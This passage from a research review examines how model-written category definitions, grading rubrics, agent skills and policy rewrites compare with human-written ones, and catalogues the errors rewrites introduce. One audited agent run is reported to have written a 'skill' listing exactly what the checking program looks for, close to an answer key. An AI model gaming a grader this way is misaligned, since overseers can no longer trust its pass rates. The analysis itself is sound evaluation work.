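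When a new text arrives, a search program compares it with the definitions and keywords and picks 15 likely categories. It then selects up to five boundary rules that are relevant to the text and those categories. The small model receives the 15 names and definitions and the selected rules, but not the keywords, and chooses one category.

One test set contains 3,080 customer queries to a bank, which the model must sort into 77 categories such as "card payment fee charged". The table gives accuracy in per cent.

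| What the small model received | Qwen3.5-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| The 77 names | 68.77 | 61.17 |
| The 77 names, each with a description | 72.95 | 65.91 |
| 15 likely categories with definitions | 77.05 | 67.76 |
| The same, with up to five boundary rules | 77.45 | 73.44 |
| One labelled example for each of the 77 categories | 74.84 | 71.62 |

The full method beat bare names by nearly 9 points for Qwen and more than 12 for Ministral, and it also beat one labelled example per category. Part of the gain comes from narrowing 77 categories to a shortlist of 15, which makes the choice easier. The shortlist included the correct category 97% of the time. Descriptions without a shortlist improved accuracy by 4 to 5 points, which is a better estimate of what the descriptions contribute by themselves.

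Boundary rules added almost 6 points for Ministral but less than half a point for Qwen. Wu and colleagues also tested Qwen with different selections of rules. With five randomly chosen rules about the candidate categories, its accuracy was 76.69%, slightly below the 77.05% it reached with no rules, so irrelevant rules may have done slight harm. Including every applicable rule gave 77.47%, practically the same as the five most relevant rules, but used about seven times as much text.

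GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.01% when it sorted the same queries itself. The full method closed about half of the gap between Qwen with bare names and GPT-5.6 Sol. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-5.6 Sol would do better when given its own definitions, so their results support writing criteria for a weaker model but don't show whether a strong model benefits from rewriting its own.

The bank queries have been public since 2020, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have seen them in training. If so, its definitions could reflect how the data set's creators used each category. Such exposure is less likely to explain the results on an industrial collection of 719 books in 38 subjects, where the full method also came first with both small models.

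### Definitions of medical concepts

A similar comparison comes from medicine, where hospitals and researchers use several large vocabularies of diseases, drugs and body parts, and someone has to match the entries in one with those in another. In *GenOM* (Song, Chen and Schmidt, 2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote a definition for each entry. A larger one, Qwen2.5-32B, then judged whether two entries meant the same thing.

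Adding definitions to names improved the ranking of the correct match on four of the five pairs of vocabularies tested. The largest gain was on two vocabularies of genetic and rare diseases, where the share of entries with the correct match in first place rose by 23.5 percentage points. Definitions made little difference on a pair that covers body parts.

The gains may depend less on the writing model's own knowledge than they appear to. Qwen2.5-7B was also given each entry's synonyms and its place in the vocabulary's hierarchy, where these were available, so its definitions could include information from the vocabulary that the names-only version lacked. A fair test of self-augmentation would give both versions the synonyms and hierarchy.

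The definitions also varied in quality. Some only rearranged the name, such as "Infarction of the middle cerebral artery" for "middle cerebral artery infarction." Song and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate a sample of definitions for correctness and for how well they distinguished an entry from its closest neighbour, with a penalty for repeating the name. Of the ten sets that Qwen2.5-7B wrote, the two for body parts received the lowest ratings, and body parts were also where definitions failed to help. Five pairs of vocabularies are too few to establish a link, but this pattern is what one would expect if only informative definitions are useful.

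Song and colleagues didn't compare these definitions with ones written by medical experts. The tutoring study compared a model's revision with one by experts, and the experts' version scored higher.

### Why some rewrites helped and others didn't

Much of the contrast comes from what the model applying the definitions started with. The banking and medical studies compared definitions with bare names, so even an ordinary definition could add something. The tutoring codebook already had an expert explanation of every label, and mainly lacked decisions about borderline remarks. The missing information also differed in kind. Banks and their customers generally mean the same thing by a card payment fee, and the phrase will have appeared many times in a large model's training data. In the tutoring codebook, two particular people had agreed where to draw the line between "revoicing" and "restating".

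The applying models also differed. Wu and colleagues used two small models that were cheap to run, and the weaker one gained more. In the tutoring study, all six were large and probably already contained most of the knowledge about teaching that GPT-5.6 Sol could add.

If a falls team screens with a small model, the banking and medical results give it some reason to add a model-written list of exercise types, but no reason to trust an age limit the model has added.

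These studies differed in the starting text, the type of missing information and the size of the applying model, so they can't show how much each one mattered. Two experiments would help to separate the effects. One would give GPT-5.6 Sol its own banking definitions and test whether it improves on 86.01%. The other would have a small model apply the tutoring codebook before and after the model-only revision. If the small model improved where the six large ones did not, the size of the applying model would explain part of the difference. Otherwise, the missing expert decisions would look like the main obstacle.

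## Measured effects on grading rubrics and agent instructions

A model grading an open-ended answer often has only the user's request to work from, without the category names it would have when labeling texts, so someone must decide what a good answer would contain. An agent faces a similar problem when it starts an unfamiliar job for which nobody has written a skill. Several studies compare model-written rubrics and skills with human-written ones and with none.

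### Rubrics for grading answers

Zhang and colleagues built RubricBench from 1,147 pairs of answers, each labeled with the answer people preferred. A judge model has to pick the preferred answer. For each request, two annotators independently wrote a rubric of yes-no checks without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged the two rubrics, keeping only the points both annotators agreed on.

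Each judge evaluated the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote from the request, and with the human-written rubric. Everything else stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
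| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

On average, judges scored about 6 points higher with their own rubric than with none, and another 26 points higher with the human-written one. DeepSeek-v3.2 accounts for nearly half of the total gain from self-written rubrics. The other six judges gained between 1.6 and 6.5 points.

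Without a rubric, two of the judges scored below chance, because the pairs were chosen to mislead. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if it met at least one of three conditions: the request made several demands at once, the worse answer looked better on the surface (for example, because it was at least 1.5 times as long), or judge models made at least two reasoning errors when comparing the answers. Judges do better unaided on ordinary pairs, which would leave less room for a gap of 26 points. Choosing pairs that had confused judge models probably also favours requests where models and people disagree about quality, which would put the models' rubrics at a disadvantage too.

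### What the generated rubrics contained

Zhang and colleagues also took rubrics from five published generation methods and compared them with the human ones, item by item.

| Method | Items per rubric | Human items covered | Generated items matching no human item |
|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
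| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |

Even the three methods that wrote 13 to 15 items per request missed 46% to 60% of the human items. CheckEval covered the most, and it starts from general criteria that people chose.

An item that matches nothing in the human rubric may still be valid, because the human rubrics list only essential conditions and the reviewer removed anything the annotators disagreed about. When Zhang and colleagues scored individual items for necessity from 1 to 5, model-written items averaged 3.68 and human-written ones 3.83. The difference would surely be larger if 70% of the model's items were worthless, so many of the unmatched items are probably reasonable points that the annotators left out. Still, 13.7% of model-written items were both very strict and barely necessary, compared with 8.4% of human-written ones.

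Items missing from the generated rubrics seem to do more damage. One user asked, in effect, what savings of 120,000 would come to after 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required a good answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric only covered the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3% to one that asked for the rate. On roughly 80 pairs about safety, judges using generated rubrics were right 25% to 39% of the time. They were right at least 88% of the time with human rubrics, which spelled out when to refuse.

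Extra computation didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% when it sampled four rubrics and 46.8% when it sampled 32. Repeatedly refining a single rubric lowered that model's score from 46.7% to 45.7%, and Gemini 3 Flash's score barely changed with either method. Two randomly chosen items from the human rubric raised Gemini 3 Flash's score to 75.4%, and eight raised it to 85.3%. A team with a few minutes per rubric would do better to write down its two most important requirements than to have the model generate 30 more rubrics.

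### Broad criteria and specific ones

Models do much better when they write general criteria for a whole type of task. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) asked GPT-4o and four other models of its generation for criteria to judge dialogue, summaries and answers to instructions. The models were given only the task description, and between 67% and 92% of their criteria, depending on the model, matched a human criterion for the same task.

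The criteria here were much broader than RubricBench's, covering qualities such as coherence and fluency, so this result conflicts less with RubricBench's than it seems to. A model can recall these qualities because they appear in many published marking schemes, whereas asking for a missing interest rate requires it to think through one particular request.

Siro and colleagues then had each model apply its own criteria with and without example scores in the prompt, to test whether its scores stayed stable. The correlation between the two sets of scores averaged about 0.8 on instruction-following and news summaries, 0.7 on dialogue, and under 0.6 on summaries of biomedical papers. Scores from different models agreed less closely.

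Even with human-written rubrics, the models' scores on biomedical summaries correlated with human scores at below 0.3, compared with 0.8 to 0.9 on dialogue and instruction-following. A rubric can include accuracy as a criterion, but the judge still has to work out whether a summary is accurate.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

*SkillsBench* tests whether skills help agents complete realistic work, such as analysing flood risk or building a spreadsheet. People wrote the skills, which could include expertise about a type of problem but not the answer to a particular task. A program checks each result. Across the current version's 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and agent software, these skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

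In the flood-risk task, agents without a skill usually improvised their statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that named the US Geological Survey's standard method and the functions that implement it, the pass rate rose to 68.5%. The method is public, so it was probably in the models' training data, but they rarely used it without the skill.

In a further test, an agent read the task and looked through its files, then wrote its own skills with the help of Anthropic's guide to skill writing. It was instructed not to solve the task. A fresh session of the same agent then attempted the task with those skills. The table gives pass rates in per cent.

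| Agent | No skill | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

All three agents scored 8 to 12 points lower with the self-written skills than with no skills. A lack of new information can't explain the drop, because a skill that adds nothing should leave the score about the same.

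An audit of individual runs found several causes, some of which have little to do with the skills' text. Ten of the twelve audited Codex and Gemini runs never opened or mentioned the skills, so bad advice doesn't explain the failures among those ten. A few runs missing from the results could account for at most 3 points of the loss. The audit covered only cases with extreme differences, so the share of unread skills may be lower overall.

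In the Claude Code version of the test, the agent wrote the skill and solved the task within one trial, so writing the skill could keep it from finishing the task. In a 3D model conversion task, the agent had already produced a correct file in a temporary folder, but the trial ended while it was still writing the skill, so it never submitted the file.

When an agent did use its skill, one wrong assumption in it could make the final result wrong. One self-written skill stated as fact that the coordinates in a 3D scan were in millimetres. Both runs that followed it reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand, though every other step was correct. The human-written skill included a warning against that assumption. Ten days after these runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the checking program to also accept the millimetre reading, which suggests that the task had left the unit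 unclear. If so, the skill had stated a firm rule where the task was unclear, much as the falls rewrite did with the age limit.

In the clearest success among the audited runs, the agent had inspected the files and listed the exact faulty components and the elements the checking program would look for. This gave the next session something close to an answer key rather than a reusable skill.

### Whether practice helps

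In *SkillEvolBench*, Lei, Wan and colleagues (2026) objected that agents in this kind of test wrote their skills before they had attempted the task or received any feedback, and that people rarely write good instructions that way either. They therefore let agents practise on 30 families of related tasks, such as resolving software conflicts or filling in templates. An agent first worked through three tasks in a family, revising its skills along the way if it chose to, and then attempted three harder tasks with the skills fixed. With ten models, this gave 900 attempts at the harder tasks under each condition.

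| What the agent had to work with | Change in success rate compared with no skill |
|---|---|
| A skill written before any attempt | −2.6 points |
| A skill written after the first attempt and revised after failures | −2.6 points |
| A skill updated after every practice task | +0.4 points |
| Summaries of its practice attempts, with no skill | +2.9 points |

Agents succeeded 23 fewer times in 900 attempts with a skill written in advance than without one. Updating the skill after every practice task removed that loss but gained only four successes. Agents did better with the record of what they had tried than with the lessons they drew from it, so they evidently left out useful detail when writing the lessons.

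Fixed human-written skills also lowered the success rate in this benchmark, by 2.4 points. Lei and colleagues had deliberately left these skills incomplete to see whether agents would fill the gaps, so the drop doesn't contradict the large gains from human-written skills in *SkillsBench*. It shows that partial guidance can be worse than none, even when people have edited it.

Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, report a slightly better result for skills written in one go. Qwen3-Coder-480B scored higher with such a skill than without one on four of six benchmarks and lower on two. Each test had only 17 to 40 tasks, and on three of the six the difference was a single task. The largest gain that didn't depend on one or two tasks was on questions from clinicians, where the score rose from 23.9% to 28.6%.

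Piao and colleagues also tested five methods that revise skills using results from practice tasks. Including the one-shot skills, 21 skills improved performance on the practice tasks, but only five kept the full improvement on new ones. One edit made a skill require a summary file for every task, instead of only for tasks that called for one. It raised the practice score by 5 points and lowered the score on new tasks by 5. Feedback does inform the model that writes the skills, but its revisions can still generalise too far from a few cases.

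### Rewriting an expert's skill

In most of the tests so far, the model had no existing instructions to protect, but many teams have instructions they want a model to improve. In November 2026, Guo, Chen and colleagues tested this in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* with six models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model received a skill written by an expert and a one-sentence description of its topic, and was told to identify problems and improve the text. It saw no tasks or results. It then rewrote its own rewrite, and so on for thirty rounds. Finally, the same model attempted tasks with the original skill and with the rewritten versions.

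The tasks were the 87 from *SkillsBench*, 760 logic questions, and 1,100 medical calculation questions, each based on a patient's notes. The table shows averages for the six models.

| Tasks | No skill | Original skill | Change after one rewrite | Change after thirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | Not tested | 40.2% | −7.1 points | −14.6 points |
| Logic questions | About 71% | 86.2% | −5.2 points | −14.7 points |
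| Medical calculations | 81.1% | 89.7% | −4.9 points | −11.1 points |

After thirty rounds, the skills for logic questions didn't help, and those for medical calculations slightly hurt performance. All six models did worse on all three sets of tasks than they did with the original. Guo and colleagues gave each agent only one skill per task, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that the benchmark's tasks have changed between versions, so the 40.2% shouldn't be compared with pass rates from other studies. Comparisons within the table aren't affected.

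The first rewrite caused about half of the final loss on the agent tasks. It matters most in practice because few teams will rewrite their criteria thirty times. These figures come from one run per task, so chance plays a large part in them. But when Guo and colleagues repeated the agent tasks several times, the first rewrite still lowered scores by 8.4 points with GPT-5.6 Luna and 7.3 points with GPT-6.1 Sol.

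### The content that a model doesn't write unaided

To see what the rewrites had removed, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version. They divided the original skill into items, such as list entries, paragraphs and blocks of code, and used a judge model to count how many of the ten skills contained each item. A count of ten means the model would supply the item anyway, and zero means it doesn't normally write it.

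Nearly half of the 6,605 items in the agent skills fell into the second group. When GPT-5.6 Luna wrote thirty more skills per topic, each of these items appeared in only about 1% of the new skills on average, so the result wasn't due to taking only ten samples.

Rewriting removed these items first. Across all three sets of tasks, 23.1% of them survived thirty rounds, compared with 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten self-written skills. Much of the damage came early, and the table shows the effect of a single rewrite on the agent skills.

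| Model | Lost: items it never writes unaided | Lost: all other items | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75.4% | 33.3% | −8.0 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.1% | 31.6% | −11.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 58.2% | 24.8% | −13.8 points |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 37.5% | 20.1% | −9.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 29.6% | 16.5% | −2.3 points |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 23.1% | 11.9% | +2.3 points |

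The two models that removed the least also did best with their rewrites. The comparison covers only six models, and for the last two the change in pass rate amounts to two tasks, but the pattern fits the idea that a cautious rewrite is safer.

The judge model counted an item as lost if the rewrite had removed it, weakened it (for instance by making a required step optional) or changed it to something else. Some of the weakened or changed items may have been improvements. But items that a model never writes unaided were more likely than others to disappear completely. Of such items lost in the first rewrite of the agent skills, only 6% were back after thirty rounds, compared with 30% of other lost items.

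The falls review's date limit is probably an item of this kind. A model asked to write screening criteria for reviews of exercise and falls would mention older people, exercise and falls nearly every time, but nothing in that request would lead it to mention the year 2000.

### Whether the lost items caused the decline

Guo and colleagues tested this by putting lost items back into the thirtieth version of each agent skill. Restoring the items the model never writes unaided recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 lost points. Restoring the other lost items recovered 4.4, and restoring all the lost items recovered 10.2.

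They take this as evidence that the first group accounts for most of a skill's value. But by their figures, the models had lost nearly twice as many items from the first group as from the second, so recovering twice as many points from the first group doesn't show that each of its items was worth more.

A second experiment is fairer because it kept the amount of text equal. Guo and colleagues deleted just under a quarter of each original skill, either from items that the model never writes unaided or from the other items. Deleting from the items it never writes lowered the pass rate by 4.6 points on average, while deleting from the others raised it by 0.6. They ran this test once per task with only two models, and for GPT-6.1 Sol the results of the two deletions differed by just two tasks. The direction of the effect is expected, since a model can fill in what it would have written anyway.

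Using a different model for the rewriting is unlikely to solve the problem. On average, 82% of the items that one model never wrote were also missing from everything another model wrote, compared with 48% expected by chance. When GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol swapped their rewritten skills, both still did worse than with the original.

The two GPT models could search the web while rewriting, so their results don't reflect self-augmentation alone. The other four models had no search tool. When Guo and colleagues turned search off for GPT-5.6 Luna on the medical calculations, thirty rewrites lowered its score by 7.0 points, compared with 4.3 points with search on.

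### Company policies

In the test closest to ordinary task criteria, the models rewrote rules instead of skills. In τ²-bench, an agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop and must follow the company's written policy. Guo and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol rewrite the two policies thirty times and then handle 164 requests. The table shows the percentage they handled correctly.

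| Policy | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| After thirty rewrites | 25.6 | 18.9 |
| With lost items restored that the model never writes unaided | 48.2 | 37.8 |
| With other lost items restored | 23.2 | 19.5 |

These losses are far larger than those for skills. A skill mostly explains how to do something, so a capable agent may find another way without it. But an agent that loses a policy rule can only guess what the company decided. Screening criteria and codebooks resemble policies in this respect. The results cover only two policies, so the exact size of the loss is a poor guide to other documents.

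### How the instruction may have contributed

The study's open-ended prompt told the models to find problems and improve the text. A model told to find problems will usually find some, even in a good document. The prompt also set a target length, so a model that added material may have had to cut something else. The results therefore don't show what would happen if the prompt told the model to keep every condition. Guo and colleagues suggest rewriting everything except the items a model never writes, but they haven't tested this.

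They did test an alternative to rewriting, in which they marked those items in the original skill and added an instruction for the agent to carry them into its plan as written. The average pass rate on the agent tasks rose by 4.8 points, and all six models improved. GPT-5.6 Luna gained 12.6 points, while four models gained three tasks or fewer. For each document, finding the items takes ten self-written skills and ten calls to a judge model, which is practical for criteria that a team will apply thousands of times.

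### Newer models

The findings from early 2026 have held up unevenly, partly because nobody has repeated all of the tests. Lei and colleagues describe the first version of *SkillsBench* as showing little average benefit from skills that agents write from nothing, while the current version shows clear losses with Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of the audited agents never opened their skills, so better agent software might reduce those losses even if the skills were no better written.

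The evidence on rewriting existing text is recent. When Guo and colleagues repeatedly ran GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September 2026, with the original skills, it passed 53% of the agent tasks, compared with 40% for GPT-5.6 Luna. But it was no more careful as an editor. In its first rewrite, it removed a larger share of the items it never writes unaided than any other model did. The study didn't include OpenAI's or Anthropic's flagship models, which might behave differently.

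The rubric gap is the least certain of the three. The newest judges in RubricBench are GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-Plus, all now some way behind the latest models. Within that group, better judges didn't write much better rubrics, though Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score with its own rubric and the smallest gap, at 22 points. The gap could well shrink with newer models, because annotators wrote the items missing from the models' rubrics using only the request, and a better model could do the same.

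## How errors enter the rewritten criteria

A lower pass rate shows that a rewrite made the criteria worse, but fixing the rewrite requires finding the clause responsible. The same few kinds of error recur, and one short rewrite can contain several.

### A request for a pillow

In *Beyond Training*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a memory system for AI agents that operate phones. To test it with requests that sounded like those of real users, they filled in templates and had a model rewrite the results. One original, for the Chinese shopping site Taobao, was "Search for a pillow on Taobao, choose domestic brand and lowest price". The model turned this into a chatty message with several new details.

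| In the rewrite | In the original | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Preferably from a domestic brand | A domestic brand | The original, in weaker form |
| Affordable | The lowest price | The original, in weaker form |
| Beige | Nothing | The user's profile |
| Next-day delivery if possible | Nothing | The user's profile |
| Memory foam | Nothing | Unknown |
| A budget of around 100 yuan | Nothing | Unknown |

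The model had also received a summary of the user's profile, so it wasn't working from its weights alone. Another request in the same test set, from a user described as budget-conscious, is for a beige keychain organiser from a domestic brand, with next-day delivery if possible. The colour and delivery date in the rewritten criteria therefore probably came from the profile. However, the organiser's price limit was 20 yuan, and neither request explains the 100 yuan limit or the memory foam.

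Liu and colleagues wanted profile details in the text because they were testing whether their system could learn a user's preferences from such requests. But the rewritten message describes a different purchase from the original request. If the cheapest domestic pillow is white polyester and sells for 30 yuan, it is the right choice under the original request but probably not under the rewrite.

Someone who reads only the rewrite can't tell the user's likely preference for beige from what looks like a guess about memory foam. The same problem arises when a team gives the model old project documents along with the criteria. To trace an added line, the team then has to check everything the model received.

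### Eight errors and their signs

The table shows how the common errors can change the falls team's sentence: "Include studies published since 2000 of exercise programmes for older people that report falls."

| Error | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | No publication date | A phrase in the original has no counterpart in the rewrite |
| Added condition | "Randomised trials of exercise programmes" | A word or clause in the rewrite has no basis in the original |
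| Narrowed or widened scope | "Physical activity" for "exercise programmes" | The new word covers different items from the old one |
| Invented threshold | "Programmes of at least 12 weeks" | A number, date or unit is new |
| Changed strength | "Should preferably report falls" | "Must", "may", "only" or a similar word has changed |
| False domain fact | "The Otago programme, a form of tai chi" | A reliable reference contradicts it |
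| Usual meaning in place of a special one | A textbook definition of a fall, when the team also counts stumbles | The definition conflicts with the team's own notes or examples |
| Generic filler | "Consider the study's overall relevance and quality" | The line would suit any review and settles no case |

A reviewer can catch a dropped condition only by starting from the original criteria and checking each phrase against the rewrite. An added condition is visible in the rewrite, but it can be short enough to miss. For example, adding the word "randomised" excludes every study of another design.

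A rewrite often changes a criterion's scope by swapping words that seem interchangeable. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026) describes a system that turns descriptions of traffic scenes into code for finding them in driving data. Its designers forbid swaps such as replacing "stopped" with "parked" or "near" with "next to". A car waiting at a red light is stopped but not parked, so a search for parked cars would miss it. They also forbid changing who is doing what to whom, because this can make the system look for the wrong road user.

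A grammatical change can do the same to the falls sentence. If "older people that report falls" becomes "older people who report falls", a requirement that studies report falls among their results turns into a requirement that participants have already fallen. The review would then miss programmes that recruited people with no history of falls.

### Changes of strength

A rewrite can keep a condition's subject and numbers but still change decisions by making the wording weaker or stronger. If "must report falls" becomes "should report falls", a study that doesn't report them might be included instead of excluded. In the other direction, a team might write that balance training "may count as exercise", intending the model to judge each case. Changing this to "counts as exercise" removes that judgement.

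Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured a closely related change, in how certain a statement sounds. They had five models paraphrase single sentences from research papers and radiology reports. Depending on the model, certainty changed in 38% to 64% of the research findings and 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, typically 1.5 to 2 times as often. Tentative wording was most at risk, and four of the five models made hedged research findings sound more certain at least half the time.

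GPT-5.4-mini judged which sentence in each pair was more certain. People often disagree on such comparisons, though the model matched their average view better than a typical person did. Some of the counted changes are therefore slight enough for readers to disagree about. The measure is less well tested on whole abstracts and reports. There, 15% to 25% of claims in abstracts changed, compared with only 2% to 5% of sentences in reports.

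Using a larger model didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27% of the radiology sentences, compared with 29% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Instructions to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve the certainty lowered the average rate of certainty changes in research findings from 51% to 40%. Increases and decreases then roughly balanced, but that doesn't correct the error in any individual criterion.

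A model may change a text's meaning even when asked only for light edits. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models significantly changed what essays meant when asked only to correct the grammar.

### An audit of hidden changes

*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, November 2026) tested whether models notice such changes. Kaliutau planted one change in each of 80 passages, for example turning "roughly 1.5 percent" into "exactly 1.5 percent" or "often" into "always". Gemma 4 31B then reworded everything except the altered sentence. Four models, including Gemma, judged whether each version kept the original meaning. The table shows how often they wrongly approved the altered text.

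| Judge | Planted change only | Rest of the passage also reworded | Reworded, judge given a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

Rewording the text around the altered sentence raised wrong approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points, even though the altered sentence was identical in both versions. In one case, DeepSeek identified the change from "often" to "always", called it "minor" and approved the passage. Giving the judges a checklist that covered each qualification, frequency word and causal claim removed nearly all the wrong approvals except Gemma's.

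Because Kaliutau planted the changes, these figures don't show how often a model changes the meaning without being told to. A review of 24 of Gemma's rewrites gives some indication. It found a possible shift in meaning besides the planted one in 20 of them, although Gemma had instructions to keep every claim and qualification. Only one reviewer made those judgements, and "possible" shifts are a broad category. Still, any extra shifts should have given the judges more reason to reject the passages, which makes the rise in approvals more worrying.

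Both studies were of factual prose, whereas criteria contain more commands than claims. A model may preserve "must" more reliably than "suggests", but the pillow rewrite turned a plain instruction into a preference.

### False facts, special meanings and filler

False domain facts are hard to spot because they read as smoothly as true ones. In *Align Documents to Questions*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) checked background passages that models had written from memory to help answer questions. They found that 33.7% of the individual facts had no support in the text retrieved for the same questions. Some of these facts will have been true but missing from the retrieved text, so the figure is the share that someone would have to look up separately, rather than an error rate.

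A definition can match a term's ordinary meaning but be wrong for a project that uses the term in a special sense. The tutoring codebook uses "near-miss" in an unusual way, and one of the project's own prompts seems to have reversed that meaning. A writing model has seen the ordinary sense of such a word far more often, so it can easily "correct" a single unusual use in a codebook. The safest evidence of a special meaning is an example from the team, such as a study counting stumbles that the team chose to include.

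Belem and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why research findings changed more than radiology sentences. Training exposes models to many general scientific claims, so they may fall back on familiar phrasing for these, but they have no stock wording for one patient's scan. The researchers also found practically no relationship between a model's belief in a claim and how the claim's certainty changed. These changes may therefore depend more on habits of style than on what the model believes about the subject.

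Filler is often harmless, but a line like "consider the study's overall quality" lets the model applying the criteria exclude a small or badly written study that meets every real condition. Deleting the line and seeing whether any decision changes is a simple way to tell whether it is filler or a vague new rule.

### How often instructions drift

The clearest count of drifting instructions comes from a speech synthesis paper, *Stabilizing Instruction Supervision for Instruct-TTS via Controllable Diversification and Drift Filtering* (Geng, Mao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with recordings labelled for features such as accent and emotion. They had a model expand the labels into written instructions for how to speak, then used the instructions to train a speech system. They checked 800 of the instructions by hand, half from free rewriting and half from rewriting under constraints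 that fixed the point of view and sentence pattern and required every label to appear.

| Type of drift | Free rewriting | Constrained rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks the line instead of explaining how to speak it | 18.3% | 7.1% |
| Plays a character instead of giving an instruction | 12.7% | 4.5% |
| Changes a label, such as the emotion or accent | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Total | 40.4% | 15.4% |

A second model then discarded suspicious instructions, about 39% of the total, and drift among the rest fell to roughly 5%.

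The total of 40.4% overstates the risk for criteria because three quarters of the drifted instructions were no longer instructions, an error anyone would notice in a screening rule. A changed label is the closest match to a changed criterion, and its rate was 9.4% without constraints and 3.8% with them.

Accuracy did not improve steadily as drift fell, although Geng and colleagues describe it that way. The speech system followed 51.0% of test instructions after training on the free rewrites, 48.9% after training on constrained but unfiltered ones, and 56.4% after training on filtered ones. The first two versions also differed in other parts of their training data. The comparison with and without the filter is cleaner, and there filtering added 7.5 points even though it left less training data. Because that gain came through training, it doesn't predict how much filtering the criteria would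 help in a prompt.

### Why one wrong clause outweighs a wrong answer

If a model misreads one abstract, the review loses one paper. A wrong clause affects every paper of a certain kind, in every run.

Suppose the falls team screens 1,000 papers, of which 200 are eligible, and the model correctly rejects the other 800. The rewritten criteria exclude care-home studies, which make up a tenth of the eligible papers. By comparison, a second model has sound criteria but a 10% chance of missing each eligible paper, independently in each run.

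| Cause of the errors | Eligible papers found in one run | Found by majority vote over five runs | Share found by the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 | 20% |
| Random misses | About 180 | About 198 | 19.8% |
| The care-home clause | 180 | 180 | 18% |

After one run, the two faulty results look the same. Voting across five runs corrects almost all the random misses, because the chance of missing the same paper in at least three of them is only 0.9%. It corrects none of the errors caused by the clause, because all five runs exclude the same 20 papers. Using five different models wouldn't help if they all follow the same text, though a model that overlooks the clause would accidentally keep a few of those papers.

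The general formula for the measured share is:

measured share = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Here p is the true share of eligible papers, a is the fraction of them wrongly excluded, and b is the fraction of ineligible papers wrongly included. With p = 0.2, a = 0.1 and b = 0, the result is 0.18. If a dropped condition instead lets in a tenth of the ineligible papers (a = 0, b = 0.1), the result is 0.28. The second error is larger because there are four times as many ineligible papers as eligible ones.

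Screening more papers makes the wrong figure look more trustworthy. With 10,000 papers from the same source, the 95% confidence interval around 18% would run from about 17.2% to 18.8%, which excludes the true 20%. The lost papers also aren't a random tenth of the relevant ones. If exercise prevents fewer falls in care homes than elsewhere, losing care-home studies will make exercise look more effective in the finished review than it is.

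### When criteria compete with other text

The rewritten criteria may conflict with other text in the prompt, such as the original wording, a guideline or a paper. Research on conflicting passages gives some idea of which text a model will follow.

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tested models on questions with two passages, one retrieved from Wikipedia and one written by a model. Only one of the passages had the right answer. GPT-4 was right at least 91% of the time when the generated passage was correct, but only 18% to 19% of the time when the Wikipedia passage was correct, even though it had answered all of those questions correctly when given the Wikipedia passage alone.

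The preference for the generated passage remained on questions where a model's answer from memory differed from both passages, so agreement with the model's memory doesn't explain it. The preference was stronger when the generated passage resembled the question more closely, and weaker when the researchers cut that passage off partway, as retrieval systems do with long articles.

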